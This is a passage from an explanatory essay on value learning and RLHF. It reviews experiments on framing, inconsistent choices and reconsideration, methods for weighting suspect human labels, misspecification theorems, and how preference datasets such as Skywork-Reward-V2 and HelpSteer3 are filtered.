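In *Who accepts Savage's axiom?* (1974), Slovic and Tversky tested which view other people would take. They gave 29 people hypothetical choices like Savage's. Those who broke the principle then read an argument for following it, and those who followed it read an argument for Allais's answers. When everyone chose again, few changed their minds, and the most common pattern of choices still broke the principle.

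In a second experiment, Slovic and Tversky gave people arguments for both sides before they chose, to avoid seeming to recommend either. People rated the argument against the principle more convincing, yet in Allais's problem most of them chose as the principle requires. A learner would therefore reach opposite conclusions about whether they accept the principle, depending on whether it trusted their ratings or their choices.

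When other researchers repeated the first experiment with 147 people playing for real money, the share who broke the principle was about 41% both before and after they read an argument, though many individuals switched. Of the 60 people who had first broken the principle, 32 followed it after reading Savage's argument. Of the 87 who had first followed it, 31 switched to Allais's pattern after reading his. Savage's argument worked noticeably better, whereas the two should have worked equally well if people had only been trying to please the experimenters.

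An experimenter who showed people only Savage's argument could have reported that about half of those who broke the principle considered that a mistake. One who showed only Allais's argument could have reported that a third of those who followed the principle thought they were wrong to. A learner that corrects people's choices based on their later revisions therefore needs to know what they read before revising.

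### Choosing the rule first

Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, avoided arguments by letting people pick their own standards. Their main experiment had 110 participants, mostly students at Ohio State University. Participants first saw general rules, illustrated with coloured circles that stood for unknown lotteries. One rule was that if you choose black when grey and white are also available, you should still choose black when grey is the only other option. For each rule, participants decided whether to let it make a later choice for them or to make that choice themselves.

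Participants accepted the six standard rules about 85% of the time. They then chose among real lotteries, which Nielsen and Rehbeck had picked because people tend to break the rules when choosing among them. Participants who had accepted a rule broke it about as often as those who hadn't. Finally, participants saw each conflict between a rule and their choices on one screen, and could drop the rule, change the choices, do both or do neither.

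To find out whether people would accept any rule an experimenter offered, Nielsen and Rehbeck also included the opposite of each rule, such as switching to grey once white has gone. Participants accepted only 11% of these. They later ran a shorter version online with 500 people, using only one of the standard rules, independence. This rule is closely related to Savage's principle and requires that a preference between two gambles stay the same when both are mixed in the same way with a third. The table shows how most people dealt with the conflicts, though a few did something else.

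| | Changed their choices to fit the rule | Dropped the rule | Left the conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six standard rules, laboratory | 47% | 13% | 37% |
| Their opposites, laboratory | 20% | 35% | 33% |
| Independence, online | 31% | 24% | 40% |
| Opposite of independence, online | 31% | 22% | 41% |

The first two rows support correction. When people changed either a rule or the choices that conflicted with it, they usually changed the choices if the rule was sensible and gave up the rule if it was silly. For the rule about black, grey and white, they changed their choices in 78% of conflicts.

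The last two rows weaken the case for correcting violations of independence. Online, people who had accepted a deliberately bad rule changed their choices to fit it just as often as people who had accepted the good one. Many may just have been following whatever rule they had ticked. People with below-average scores on a reasoning test were about twice as likely to change their choices to fit independence as to drop it, while those with above-average scores did each about equally often. Nielsen and Rehbeck warn that these differences are hard to interpret, but they provide little evidence that careful thought leads people to independence.

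One participant switched all the choices that broke the rule, and wrote that they were "the ones that troubled me most to choose". The rule may have been a tie-breaker where this person had no clear preference. If so, a learner that recorded the new choices as long-held tastes would be too confident.

The laboratory results also show why a learner shouldn't assume people endorse every choice they leave alone. The most popular rule was to take one lottery over another if, for any amount, it gives a better chance of winning more than that amount. Participants accepted this rule 90% of the time, and it is hard to imagine a good reason for breaking it. But when their choices broke it, they corrected the choice in only 29% of cases and left the conflict alone in 49%. They may not have understood the conflict, or may have been tired. In another version, where refusing a rule cost $1 and people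 therefore faced more conflicts, they left 33% of the first conflicts alone and 65% of the last.

### The same retirement, described twice

Benjamin and colleagues asked 596 Cornell students to make hypothetical investments that would determine how much they could spend each year from age 65. The students faced the same options in several forms, such as two coin tosses in a row or a single lottery with the combined odds. The researchers then showed them pairs of their answers that conflicted, without stating any rules, and asked whether it made sense to choose differently in the two situations. Students could change either answer, swap both or keep both.

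The main safeguard was to include, as a placebo, pairs that already agreed. These made up about half of the pairs that students reconsidered, so the researchers could measure how often people change an answer merely because they are asked about it. Among the 237 students who returned for a second session two to four weeks later, that happened 1.9% of the time, while they revised 46.0% of the conflicting pairs to make them agree.

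The placebo doesn't remove every hint. On the screens with conflicting answers, the instructions used "but" to contrast the student's two choices. The screens with matching answers had no such word, and Benjamin and colleagues recommend using "and" in future experiments. Students admitted to choosing what they thought the experimenters wanted for only 1% of their revisions and 3% of their refusals to revise.

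By the end of the second session, the rate of inconsistent answers had fallen from 22.4% to 8.4%, and circular preferences had fallen from 38.1% of possible cases to 5.3%. One kind of inconsistency barely changed, going from 13.9% to 14.2%. In this pattern, some students' choices late in life depended on whether they had earlier turned down a safe investment. Frank's choices on the game show also depended on what he could have won, though the students didn't all react in the same direction. Since reconsidering didn't make this pattern less common, a learner has little reason to correct it.

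Benjamin and colleagues expected students to revise towards their answers to the simpler versions, but found no sign of it. No single way of describing the investments predicted what students would choose after thinking again. This is evidence against having a learner skip the questioning and rely on the simplest description.

When students revised their answers, they said in 45.7% of cases that they had made a mistake the first time, and in another 38.4% that answering all the questions had changed what they wanted. Benjamin and colleagues count both as support for consistency, because they think the questions helped students understand their own preferences. But a learner should treat them differently. If the first answer was a mistake, the learner should correct its record of what the student wanted at the time. If the questions changed what the student wanted, the first answer was accurate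 when the student gave it. By these figures, students revised and admitted a mistake in only about a fifth of all the conflicts.

Good corrections should also last. Students averaged 1.1 sets of circular preferences at the start of the first session and 0.1 at the end, but 0.8 at the start of the second. Their corrections may still have been sincere, since a person can sincerely correct a mistake and make it again a month later, as people do with spelling.

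A better test is whether the revised answers from the two sessions agree. Among students who saw the same sums of money both times, 72.5% of first answers matched across sessions, compared with 77.7% of revised answers. If each answer is an independent draw from the standard choice model, students picked the option they favoured about 84% of the time at first and 87% after revising, which corresponds to raising β by about a fifth. Benjamin and colleagues' own model shows a larger improvement, a 70% fall in the variance of random error over the two sessions, but that figure partly reflects agreement between answers students had just seen side by side.

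### Is there a rational agent inside?

In *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (2016), Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden object to correcting people's choices for bias. They argue that economists who do this picture each person as a rational agent trapped inside an error-prone psychological shell, and try to work out what that agent wants. But no psychological theory, they say, explains how such an agent would come to have consistent preferences.

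Suppose a cafeteria customer takes cake when the cake is at the front of the counter and fruit when the fruit is. Infante and colleagues ask what this customer would choose with perfect reasoning. Perfect reasoning can correct false beliefs and bad logic, but the customer may have neither. They may just feel more like cake when it is in front of them, and logic doesn't determine how strongly anyone should want cake. The cafeteria also can't use a neutral arrangement to reveal the customer's real preference, because any arrangement puts some food at the front.

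The philosopher Daniel Hausman replied that economists can attribute stable preferences to someone without believing in an inner agent. On his view, a purified preference is "an account, which the agent can affirm or dispute, of what matters most" to the real person. He accepted that such an account is a problem if nobody can learn it from what people do. Benjamin and colleagues offer their procedure as one way to learn it, because it lets people affirm or dispute their choices.

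Bernheim shares the critics' doubts about true preferences but still corrects some choices. He distinguishes direct judgements, about what people care about for its own sake, from indirect ones, about how to get it. In his view, behavioural economics has found many errors in indirect judgements but none in direct ones. Lonnie's order of milk is an indirect judgement, because he wants to feel better and is wrong about what will help. A learner can correct it without assuming an inner Lonnie who has a complete ranking of drinks. The cafeteria customer who knows what both foods taste like has made no comparable error. Infante and colleagues' objection therefore does not rule out correcting factual mistakes, but it is strong against a learner that tries to calculate the one dessert the customer really prefers.

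A choice that looks like a factual error can also have another explanation. Benjamin and colleagues describe a study in which Zhang and Abaluck helped older Americans use an official website to find the cheapest insurance for their prescriptions. Few wanted to switch. Some had a plan that a relative had picked, and others were content with their plan and worried that a new one might be worse in some way they hadn't foreseen. A learner that compared only prices would have overruled everyone who wanted to keep a more expensive plan.

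Joe Carlsmith's essay *On the limits of idealized values* (2021) raises a different difficulty. Even if everyone agrees to defer to idealised preferences, somebody must still decide which facts the idealised person learns first, how long they reflect, whom they talk to and what mood they are in. Different procedures can lead the same person to different conclusions, and Carlsmith argues that nothing independent of the person's present attitudes makes one procedure the right one. The ticket experiment is a small example, since people moved in opposite directions depending on whether they read Savage's case or Allais's. Carlsmith still thinks that imagined wiser selves can be good advisers, but that real people have to decide how far to follow them.

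Yudkowsky's proposal has a partial answer, because the AI would act only where the extrapolated wishes agree. A comment on Stuart Armstrong's essay *Our values are underdefined, changeable, and manipulable* gives a simple version of this rule. According to legend, the ancient Sumerians reconsidered sober decisions when drunk and drunken decisions when sober, and acted only if both selves agreed. The rule avoids deciding which self is the real one, but somebody still has to choose which selves get a vote. Armstrong points out that giving weight to drunken values is itself a decision, which people will probably make sober. Adding more versions of a person to the vote makes the result less arbitrary but leaves fewer questions on which they all agree, just as Bernheim and Rangel's ranking can compare fewer options when more frames count.

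### Training the raters or changing the target

In RLHF, designers can try to prevent misleading answers instead of correcting them afterwards. Stephane Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested this in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025). A learner that learns from raters' comparisons of clips of behaviour has to assume what the raters are judging. Suppose one clip shows a delivery driver earning 5 of 10 possible points, and another shows a driver earning 3 of 3. A rater who judges results will prefer the first clip, and a rater who judges the quality of the driving will prefer the second. If the learner assumes the wrong basis for the rating, it will draw the wrong conclusion about what the rater values.

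Three remedies each made people's answers fit the learner's assumed model significantly better: showing raters the quantity that the learner assumed they were judging, training them to judge by it, and rewording the question. The aim was to change how people express their values without changing the values themselves.

This is a sensible remedy for ambiguous questions. If half the raters judge results and half judge driving, telling them which to judge is better than lowering β for everybody. But the first remedy requires researchers to know the reward function already, since they calculate the displayed quantities from it. Nobody knows that function when the learner is still trying to discover what people value. It is also harder to check that training has not changed people's values. The Cornell students were not told to judge in a particular way, but they still attributed more than a third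 of their revisions to a change in what they wanted.

Better agreement with a model is weak evidence that the model is right. A rater trained to judge only driving might stop marking down drivers who frighten pedestrians, because the training didn't mention pedestrians. The learner's data would then fit the model better but contain less information about what the rater cares about.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that even perfectly corrected preferences would be the wrong thing to optimise, because people construct their preferences from reasons and values. They think learning a reward function suits narrow tasks in which people are willing to trade their values off against one another. For other tasks, they argue that an AI system should follow the standards appropriate to its social role, such as the standards for a good assistant, and that the people affected should negotiate those standards.

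In a disease outbreak, a good public health adviser would describe both programmes in full, including how many people would live and die under each, and would refuse to exploit the wording, whatever the public preferred after hearing half the facts. Following that standard could remove some of the need to decide which wording reveals people's true preferences. But someone must still choose a programme, and if officials ask the public how to choose, the answers may depend on how the question is worded, even when it is about standards.

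### Would the person disown the choice?

Under a modest rule, a value learner would discount a choice only if the person would disown it after seeing the facts and their other choices. The rule doesn't assume that people have an inner rational agent, and the learner wouldn't correct eccentric people's choices if they are content with them.

The rule works well when the person can point to something they got wrong. Ben, for example, will disown his choice of anchovies as soon as he reads the tin. The rule also protects choices that people defend. When students in the retirement experiment refused to revise their choices, their most common reason, given 57% of the time, was that the two situations really were different.

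The rule is less reliable when people say nothing. Nielsen and Rehbeck's participants left many poor choices in place, and a learner that treated this as approval would keep giving them worse lotteries. If almost everyone accepts a principle and nobody can give a reason for a choice that violates it, the learner should ask the person again, more clearly, before concluding that they want an exception.

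Correcting for bias fails when the way a question is asked creates the preference it is meant to measure. Armstrong's essay cites a survey from around 1950 that asked Americans whether communist journalists should be free to report from the United States, and 36% agreed. When then asked whether American journalists should be free to report from the Soviet Union, 66% agreed. When the questions came in the reverse order, 90% supported the American journalists and 73% then supported the communist ones. With β = 1, a learner would estimate that people opposed letting the communist journalists in by 0.58 or favoured it by 0.99, depending on which question came first.

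Asking people to reconsider wouldn't reveal which estimate is right, because the second question in each survey already gave them a chance to be consistent with their first answer. Those who had approved of Americans reporting from Moscow could also admit communist reporters, and those who had refused communist reporters could also oppose Americans reporting from Moscow. Armstrong's explanation is that most people held mild versions of two ideals, a free press and loyalty to their country, and the first question brought one of them to mind. He adds that people can come to hold such views strongly when somebody attacks them. Confronting a person with an inconsistency could therefore turn a passing answer into a firm one, which the learner would then find very stable.

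The disease problem may be similar. If Goldin and Reck's assumptions hold, half of the 1981 students would have switched programmes when the wording changed. Suppose researchers showed the students both wordings, and 60% of the switchers settled on the sure programme. With the 22% who would have chosen it under either wording, support would be 52%. If a second group saw the deaths wording first and only 40% of its switchers settled on the sure programme, support would be 42%. Both groups would have rejected their inconsistent answers, but the majority a learner inferred from either figure would depend on which wording came first.

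A learner can check for this by varying the order of its questions from person to person, giving people the arguments on both sides, and including some choices that need no correction. It should also return weeks later to see what people choose without a prompt. If people give the same answer under all these conditions, the learner can correct the original choice with some confidence. If the answer depends on the conditions, it should keep the answers as a range, as with Hana's $3 and $5. If the system's designers would find some answers more convenient, other people should set the questions. The same caution applies to a system that can choose its own questions.

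## How can a learning algorithm give suspect choices less weight?

Most value learners learn from recorded choices made by people they can't question, just as nobody can now ask the students of 1981 whether they stand by their disease-outbreak answers. Any allowance for misleading wording or haste therefore has to go into the calculation. A designer can change how much each choice counts, or add a term for how the situation shifted it. These methods lead to very different conclusions when applied to the students' answers.

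### Six treatments of the same answers

Of 152 students who saw the lives-saved wording, 72% chose the sure programme, compared with 22% of the 155 who saw the deaths wording. Suppose a learner is estimating the share who would choose the sure programme if the wording had no influence. The ranges below are 95% intervals that account only for the limited number of students.

| Treatment | Estimate | Range |
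|---|---|---|
| Pool all the answers at face value | 47% | 41–52% |
| Give every answer a fifth of its weight | 47% | 34–59% |
| Discard every answer | None | None |
| Subtract equal and opposite effects of the two wordings | 46% | 40–52% |
| Treat the lives-saved wording as neutral | 72% | 65–79% |
| Treat the deaths wording as neutral | 22% | 15–29% |

Pooling the answers assumes that the mix of wordings in the dataset is the right one, because the result depends on how many people saw each wording. If 300 students had read about lives saved and 100 about deaths, the pooled figure would have been about 60%.

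Discounting both groups equally leaves the estimate at 47% and widens the range, as if the experiment had included only 61 students. But the sample size was not the reason to distrust the students' answers. The wider range still excludes 22% and 72%, the only shares observed.

Lowering β for every answer does no better. As with the petrol sign, it inflates the estimated reward difference, and the model still predicts 47%. In the standard choice model, a positive β can move a share towards or away from 50%, but not across it. Random error therefore can't explain why 72% of students chose the sure programme if they preferred the gamble, or why only 22% did if they preferred the sure programme. Whatever their true preference, the model needs a term for the wording to explain at least one of these figures.

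Suppose the lives-saved wording adds d to the appeal of the sure programme and the deaths wording subtracts the same amount. With β = 1, the model has two equations:

r + d = 0.94

r − d = −1.27

Adding them gives an underlying difference r of −0.16, which corresponds to 46% choosing the sure programme. Subtracting them gives a shift d of about 1.1, about seven times the magnitude of the underlying preference.

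The conclusion therefore depends on how much of the 2.21 gap between the two wordings the learner attributes to each. If the lives-saved wording caused half of the gap, a narrow majority prefers the gamble. If it caused less than 43%, a majority prefers the sure programme. Data from more students would narrow the ranges in the table, but choosing which row to use requires a normative assumption.

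Other experiments can inform that assumption. A designer might decide that people judge best when they read a full description of both programmes. In DeKay's 2026 experiment, full descriptions gave estimates of 1.10 and 0.62 under the two wordings, with a midpoint of 0.86. The usual "saved" description was 0.30 above this midpoint and the "die" description 0.76 below it, so the "saved" description caused 28% of the gap. If the same division held in 1981, the underlying share for the sure programme would be 58%, a majority. This figure is rough, because DeKay's participants were different people who also answered questions about droughts, investments and wildfires. But this standard is easier to defend than splitting the gap in half just because the arithmetic is easy.

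A single shift d also treats everyone as equally susceptible. *Frame-dependent Random Utility* (2025), a study of products that sellers display, recommend or label, notes that people respond to framing in different ways and that records of overall choices make it hard to tell who was affected. Under Goldin and Reck's assumptions, half of the 1981 students would have changed their choice with the wording, and the other half would have chosen the same option either way. A shift of 1.1 might then be an average that fits no individual student.

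### An AI judge for each choice

Instead of treating all answers to a badly worded question alike, a learner can try to pick out the answers that went wrong. Horter and colleagues use a language model as a judge. It reads a question, the possible answers and the annotator's choice, and estimates the probability D that the choice reflects a cognitive bias. The learner then sets a separate β for that choice:

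β = 1 / (1 + exp(−k(θ − D)))

The threshold θ is the value of D at which β falls to a half, and k controls how sharply it falls. In the larger of the two experiments, θ was 0.4 and k was 30. A choice with a 30% probability of bias therefore got a β of 0.95, and one with a 50% probability got 0.05. With these settings, the method is closer to discarding suspect choices than to discounting them.

One example is the Linda problem, which Tversky and Kahneman published in 1983. People read that Linda is outspoken, studied philosophy and cared about social justice as a student. They then say whether she is more likely to be a bank teller, or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. Most choose the second, although every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller.

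If three of four annotators give the wrong answer, a reward model with the same β for all of them will score the wrong answer higher, whatever the value of β.

Now suppose the correct choice has a different β from the three wrong ones. Starting from equal scores, raising the correct answer's score slightly makes the correct label more probable, at a rate proportional to its β, and the three wrong labels less probable, at a combined rate proportional to three times theirs. The best fit therefore scores the correct answer higher only if its β is more than three times as large as theirs. With a β of 0.95 for the correct choice and 0.05 for each wrong one, the best fit scores the correct answer about 2.5 higher, even though three-quarters of the annotators rejected it.

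Horter and colleagues tested this on CogBias, a collection of about 30,000 multiple-choice cases. They reduced each case to one correct and one biased answer, then created labels, a fixed proportion of which favoured the biased answer. They trained reward models on these labels and used those models to train Mistral-7B, a small language model from 2023. Before this training, Mistral-7B answered 42.4% of the test questions correctly.

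| Correct labels to biased labels | Same β for every label | β set by the judge |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| 1 to 3 | 1.8% | 67.6% |
| 1 to 5 | 1.8% | 53.5% |

Guessing between two answers would score about 50%, so a score of 1.8% means the model had learned the biased answers almost perfectly. Values of β from 0.1 to 1 and random values all gave similar results. The judge's weights made a large difference, but training with them barely changed the model's score on an unrelated test of truthfulness.

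A second dataset, BRU, gave weaker evidence. The judge's weights raised the score to 49.2%, compared with 9–10% for a constant β, but the 8.3-point improvement over the untrained model was too small to distinguish from chance on a test set of only 21 questions.

The method depends on the judge's ability to detect bias. On CogBias, the judge picked out the more biased answer more than 85% of the time for 21 types of bias, and for each of these the trained model scored over 80 points higher than with a constant β. For four other types, the judge was right less than 55% of the time and the gain was at most 1 point. The judge was a small 2023 model, so a current one would probably detect more types.

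No human annotator took part, and the simulated labels favoured the wrong answer by three to one on every question in the main test. The judge, which Horter and colleagues had calibrated with 20 annotated examples for each type of bias, turned the learner towards the right answer. The experiment shows that an AI that understands probability can stop bad labels from making another AI worse at reasoning about probability. That is useful, but the questions had correct answers, so the experiment tested errors of reasoning and provides no evidence that a judge can tell a distorted preference from an unpopular one.

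### Doubting the question or doubting the answer

Horter and colleagues also tested a version on the BRU data in which β depended only on how likely the judge thought the question was to provoke a bias, not on which answer the annotator had chosen. The trained model got 9.4% right, compared with 9.9% when β was the same for everyone. The model got 54.6% right when β depended on the chosen answer, and 50.2% when β depended on both the question and the answer.

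In the Linda problem, if every label gets the same low β, the three wrong labels still outweigh the correct one. The learner also loses some of its best evidence, because a person who avoids a tempting mistake has shown that they were paying attention.

This result applies to any rule that discounts choices made in contrived situations, because such a rule weights a choice by the situation, regardless of which option the person chose. The rule can change which option the learner ranks highest only if the learner also has evidence about the same values from ordinary situations.

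Discounting particular answers is more powerful, but also more dangerous when nobody knows which answer is right. For example, the learner could discard any of the 307 answers to the disease problem that a judge finds suspect.

| What the judge regards as biased | Share of remaining answers for the sure programme |
|---|---|
| Any choice that goes along with its wording | 44% |
| Gambling under the deaths wording | 77% |
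| Choosing the sure programme under the lives-saved wording | 17% |

The judge in the top row keeps the students who resisted the wording they saw. Goldin and Reck's method relies on the same students, so it also gives 44%. The other two judges remove answers from only one side, and the resulting shares, 77% and 17%, are more extreme than the students' actual shares under either wording.

All three judges could give a reasonable explanation of their suspicions. A designer can check a judge against logic on the Linda problem, but only against another opinion on the disease problem. Horter and colleagues acknowledge the risk of paternalism and reply that they reinterpret people's choices only where long-running experiments have shown people to be less rational. This reply is more convincing for the Linda problem than for framing effects like the one in the disease problem.

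### Where a weight can come from

Without the judge, it is hard for a learner to work out from the choices themselves which situations make people unreliable. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) shows why. It gives each prompt its own noise level q, which serves as 1/β. The learner can infer only the difference in reward divided by q, so it can't separate the reward difference from the noise level for any prompt.

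Suppose 60% of annotators prefer one answer to another. The difference in reward could be 0.4 with ordinary noise, or 2 with five times as much noise. A learner can't tell from these choices alone whether the prompt was confusing or the answers were nearly equally good. It needs other information, or an assumption that links one prompt to another.

*Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) uses a related model in which every answer has an average value and a spread, which the learner fits together. The model can therefore represent both answers that people disagree about and answers that they are indifferent to. The spread can explain why people disagree about an answer. But it is still a kind of noise, so it can't by itself explain why a word such as "die" sways most people in the same direction.

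People's own reports are a possible outside source, but they are less dependable than they seem. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) describes experiments by Petter Johansson and colleagues in which people chose between photographs of faces and the researchers secretly swapped the chosen one for the other. People noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time, and confidently explained choices they had never made. An annotator who defends a label may therefore be inventing reasons on the spot. Some explanations may still be useful, but a learner shouldn't raise β just because somebody sounds sure.

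Researchers can better estimate β from a task in which they already know what people are trying to achieve. In *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, Gaurav Ghosal and colleagues propose giving people a known reward function, watching how well they pursue it, and choosing the β that best fits their behaviour. The learner then uses this β when the reward function is unknown.

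The canteen could do this by paying diners to pick the cheaper of two dishes, with the same difference in price each time. If they succeed 95% of the time on familiar menus and 73% on strange ones, the log-odds are 2.94 and 0.99, so β is about a third as large on strange menus. This gives the designer a measured discount for that kind of strangeness. However, the measurement covers only mistakes about price, and diners may read more carefully when paid to.

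Ghosal and colleagues fitted a separate β for each kind of feedback, because some kinds are harder to give than others. They tested this with simulated people and then with seven real ones, who guided a character around a grid with deliberately slippery controls and also compared finished routes. Fitting β made the learner better at interpreting their demonstrations, which the controls had made less accurate. It made little difference for comparisons, which people answered almost perfectly. The benefit was greatest when the learner could choose what to ask for, because it then relied on comparisons. A study of seven people on one grid can't establish how large the benefit would be elsewhere, but it shows why a single β for every task is a poor default.

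The simulated people also had systematic biases that no value of β describes exactly. A fitted β still helped when they were short-sighted or cared too much about the most intense moment of an experience, but not when they overestimated the chance of good outcomes. For these optimists, the best β varied considerably between reward functions, so a value measured on one task was a poor guide to the next.

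When no measurement is available, Ghosal and colleagues recommend a low guess for β, since setting it too low mostly slows learning. But their learner chose among a fixed set of 1,000 reward functions, which limited how large a difference in reward it could infer. A learner without such a limit can respond to a low β by exaggerating the difference.

### What a wrong model of error costs

Every treatment except pooling and discarding relies on an account of how people make mistakes, and every such account is somewhat inaccurate. It therefore matters in practice whether a nearly correct account leads to nearly correct values.

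Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, study how errors in a model of a person affect the reward function inferred from that person's behaviour. They show that a deliberately designed, tiny bias in behaviour can produce an arbitrarily large error in the inferred reward function. Under certain mathematical conditions, though, the error in the reward function grows at most in proportion to the error in the model. They found support for this more hopeful result in simulated control tasks and in data from ten people.

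Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, are less hopeful. They point out that the favourable result holds only if a single reward function fits the data best, which is rarely true. It also requires a further condition that Hong and colleagues don't show to be common. Skalse and Abate also object to how Hong and colleagues measure error, because two reward functions with only tiny values count as close even when one is the exact opposite of the other. They instead use a measure that is zero only when two reward functions rank every possible policy in the same order.

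They prove that, by this measure, neither the standard choice model nor any other model in which behaviour changes smoothly with reward can guarantee a small error, however slightly the observed behaviour differs from what the model expects. The reason is clearest when people are nearly indifferent. Someone who values the sure programme 0.02 more than the gamble will choose the sure programme 50.5% of the time, and someone who values it 0.02 less will choose it 49.5% of the time. Their preferences are opposite, but a learner would need almost 40,000 answers from each of them to be reasonably confident which is which. If it has misjudged the effect of the wording by as little as 0.03, it will get one of them wrong no matter how many answers it collects.

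This mistake does very little harm to a person who really is nearly indifferent, but it could do a lot of harm to someone who cares strongly and was choosing carelessly. A learner can't distinguish these people using only their choices between the two programmes. The theorem is therefore less alarming for everyday matters than for cases like the disease problem, where many lives are at stake and there is some reason to think that people answered badly.

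If a person follows the standard model with the same β for every choice, and the learner has seen everything they would do, using the wrong β stretches or shrinks all the rewards without changing their ranking. But Ghosal and colleagues' warning about high values of β still applies to learners that, like theirs, have seen only a few choices.

Mistakes about how people weigh the future are much worse. Suppose a person multiplies each reward by 0.9 for every step they have to wait. To them, gaining 900 for entering a room and losing 1,000 for leaving it one step later cancel out. A learner that knows this cannot tell whether they have such feelings about the room or none. If the person's true figure is 0.91, the two add up to −10, which could easily outweigh everything else they care about on that walk. Skalse and Abate prove that no error in this figure, however small, is safe in general,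 and that the same is true of errors about what the person's actions will lead to. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) finds the same weakness even when the learner only has to identify the best policies, not rank the others.

These results are about guarantees, and they allow for very strange reward functions, such as one in which a person gains 900 by walking into a room. Skalse and Abate accept that a learner might avoid the problem by considering only plausible reward functions, as long as the true one is among them. The result about the future also doesn't apply to a single choice between two programmes, because that choice involves no sequence of steps.

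The result about consequences is more relevant to unusual situations, where people often have mistaken or unexpected beliefs about what will happen, like a student who reads "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200". A learner can try to infer these beliefs as well as the person's values. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) cites a method by Gong and Zhang for inferring both when the beliefs are about how an environment works. The learner still needs some assumption to distinguish beliefs from values, as it did with Ruth's £7 lentils.

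The usual reward model in chatbot training gives each answer one score, so it can't represent preferences that run in a circle. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) constructs an example with four answers, a, b, c and d. People prefer b to d 98% of the time, d to c 94% of the time and c to b 64% of the time. Averaged over the comparisons of a or b with c or d, the log-odds favour a and b, but the best-fitting scores are higher on average for c and d. The example is artificial and is meant to show that such a reversal is possible, not that it is common. But contrived comparisons are a likely place to find circles, because people may judge each pair by whatever differs most visibly within it. A designer who has collected comparisons for every pair can look for circles before fitting any scores.

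### Options the person never considered

A learner can also misread a sensible choice if it is wrong about which options the person considered. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) gives the example of a supermarket that sells two packets of peanuts. One is expensive and has flashy packaging, and the other is cheaper and plainer and contains more peanuts. A shopper notices only the flashy one and buys it. A robot that assumes she compared both will conclude that she likes flashy packets, high prices and fewer peanuts.

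Lowering β makes the robot less sure of this after one trip, but it still leans toward the wrong conclusion. To correct the mistake, it needs to remove the plain packet from the list of options. Her choice then gives no evidence about packaging, though it still suggests that she wanted peanuts.

Freedman and colleagues simulated people choosing routes through small grids, where some routes crossed lava. They varied which routes the person had considered and which ones the robot listed as considered. Errors in the robot's list often made no difference to what it did next. When the list contained all the routes the person had considered and a better one they had missed, the average loss was 0.23. When it contained the better route but left out some that the person had considered, the average was 2.06, mostly because of a few very large losses.

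In one of these, the person could choose only between two long routes through lava, and took the slightly less bad one. The robot wrongly believed that the alternatives were shorter and crossed less lava, so the person seemed to have picked the worst route available. It inferred that they wanted to spend a long time in lava, when they actually wanted to avoid it. Freedman and colleagues suggest giving the robot a generous list of possible options, because such a reversal can happen only when the list leaves out options the person really had. The peanut example shows that a generous list can also cause errors. Because the researchers mostly generated the lists at random, their averages can't show how often real people's oversights would cause either kind of error.

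One advantage of contrived situations is that the learner usually knows what the options were. In an experiment, they are printed on the page, though the learner may not know how carefully anyone read them. In a supermarket with thousands of products, it can only guess which ones a shopper saw. A learner that discounts laboratory choices but not shopping choices could therefore be giving more weight to the data it understands less well. To find out about the peanuts, the shop would have to set up a slightly contrived situation, such as putting the two packets side by side for a week.

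## How do today's preference datasets treat unusual choices?

Few developers estimate a separate β for each recorded choice. Most instead decide before training which choices to keep. They screen raters, remove ratings that look wrong, and often have another AI model do the rating. Their papers seldom discuss unusual situations, but these steps largely determine whether choices made in such situations reach the learner.

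As of 2026, no developer of an open model had released all its human preference data along with its collection methods, according to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. The largest recent releases of human data come from NVIDIA's HelpSteer project. Collecting human data is slow and expensive, so many new projects use AI feedback instead.

### From 40 million pairs to 26 million

For *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) gathered 40 million pairs of answers from public datasets and kept 26 million to train a family of reward models. Human annotators first checked a small set of pairs under a strict protocol. They had to check facts with a search engine, and they could consult AI models but not leave the decision to them. A group of AI judges then labelled many more pairs, using the most similar human-checked pairs as examples.

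In this first stage, Liu and colleagues concentrated on difficult cases. They tested their reward model on the human-checked pairs, then retrieved similar unchecked pairs. They retrieved eight if the model gave the right answer a 50% chance or less, four at 60%, and only one at 95%. The model therefore got more data on the kinds of cases it got wrong or was unsure about.

The first stage produced about 1 million pairs. Most of the rest came from a second stage with no human checks. Liu and colleagues had moved every pair with an original human label into the first stage, so no human had ever judged the pairs in the second. They kept a pair without further review if their best reward model confidently agreed with its existing label, and ran additional automatic checks on the others.

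This kind of check favours ordinary choices. Suppose a developer trains a reward model on normal days at Ruth's canteen, and it learns that people take the cheaper dish. It would confidently approve thousands of cheap lunches, but Ruth's £7 lentils would go to an AI judge, which might well decide that she had meant to order the beef. The only lunch that showed she avoided meat would then be counted as evidence that she was willing to eat it. Liu and colleagues ran the check on labels that weren't human, so they didn't overrule anyone, but a developer who ran it on human choices could overrule the people who made them.

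Their largest model beat every other open reward model on seven benchmarks in July 2025. Those benchmarks mostly test whether a model gives correct answers or predicts common preferences, so the result doesn't show how well the model handles uncommon preferences.

### Three ratings out of five

*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a dataset built at NVIDIA in which people made every choice. More than 6,400 annotators from 77 countries and regions compared about 40,000 pairs of answers. Annotators needed a relevant degree to judge science questions and experience as software engineers to judge code. Three to five people rated each pair on a scale from −3 (the first answer is much better) to 3 (the second is much better). The scale had no zero, so annotators could not rate two answers as equally good, though they could say that neither was valid.

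Wang and colleagues dropped a pair if any annotator called both answers invalid. For each remaining pair, they kept the three ratings closest to one another. If those three differed by more than 2 points, they dropped the pair, because the task was probably "overly subjective" or some annotators had missed something important. Otherwise they averaged them and rounded the result.

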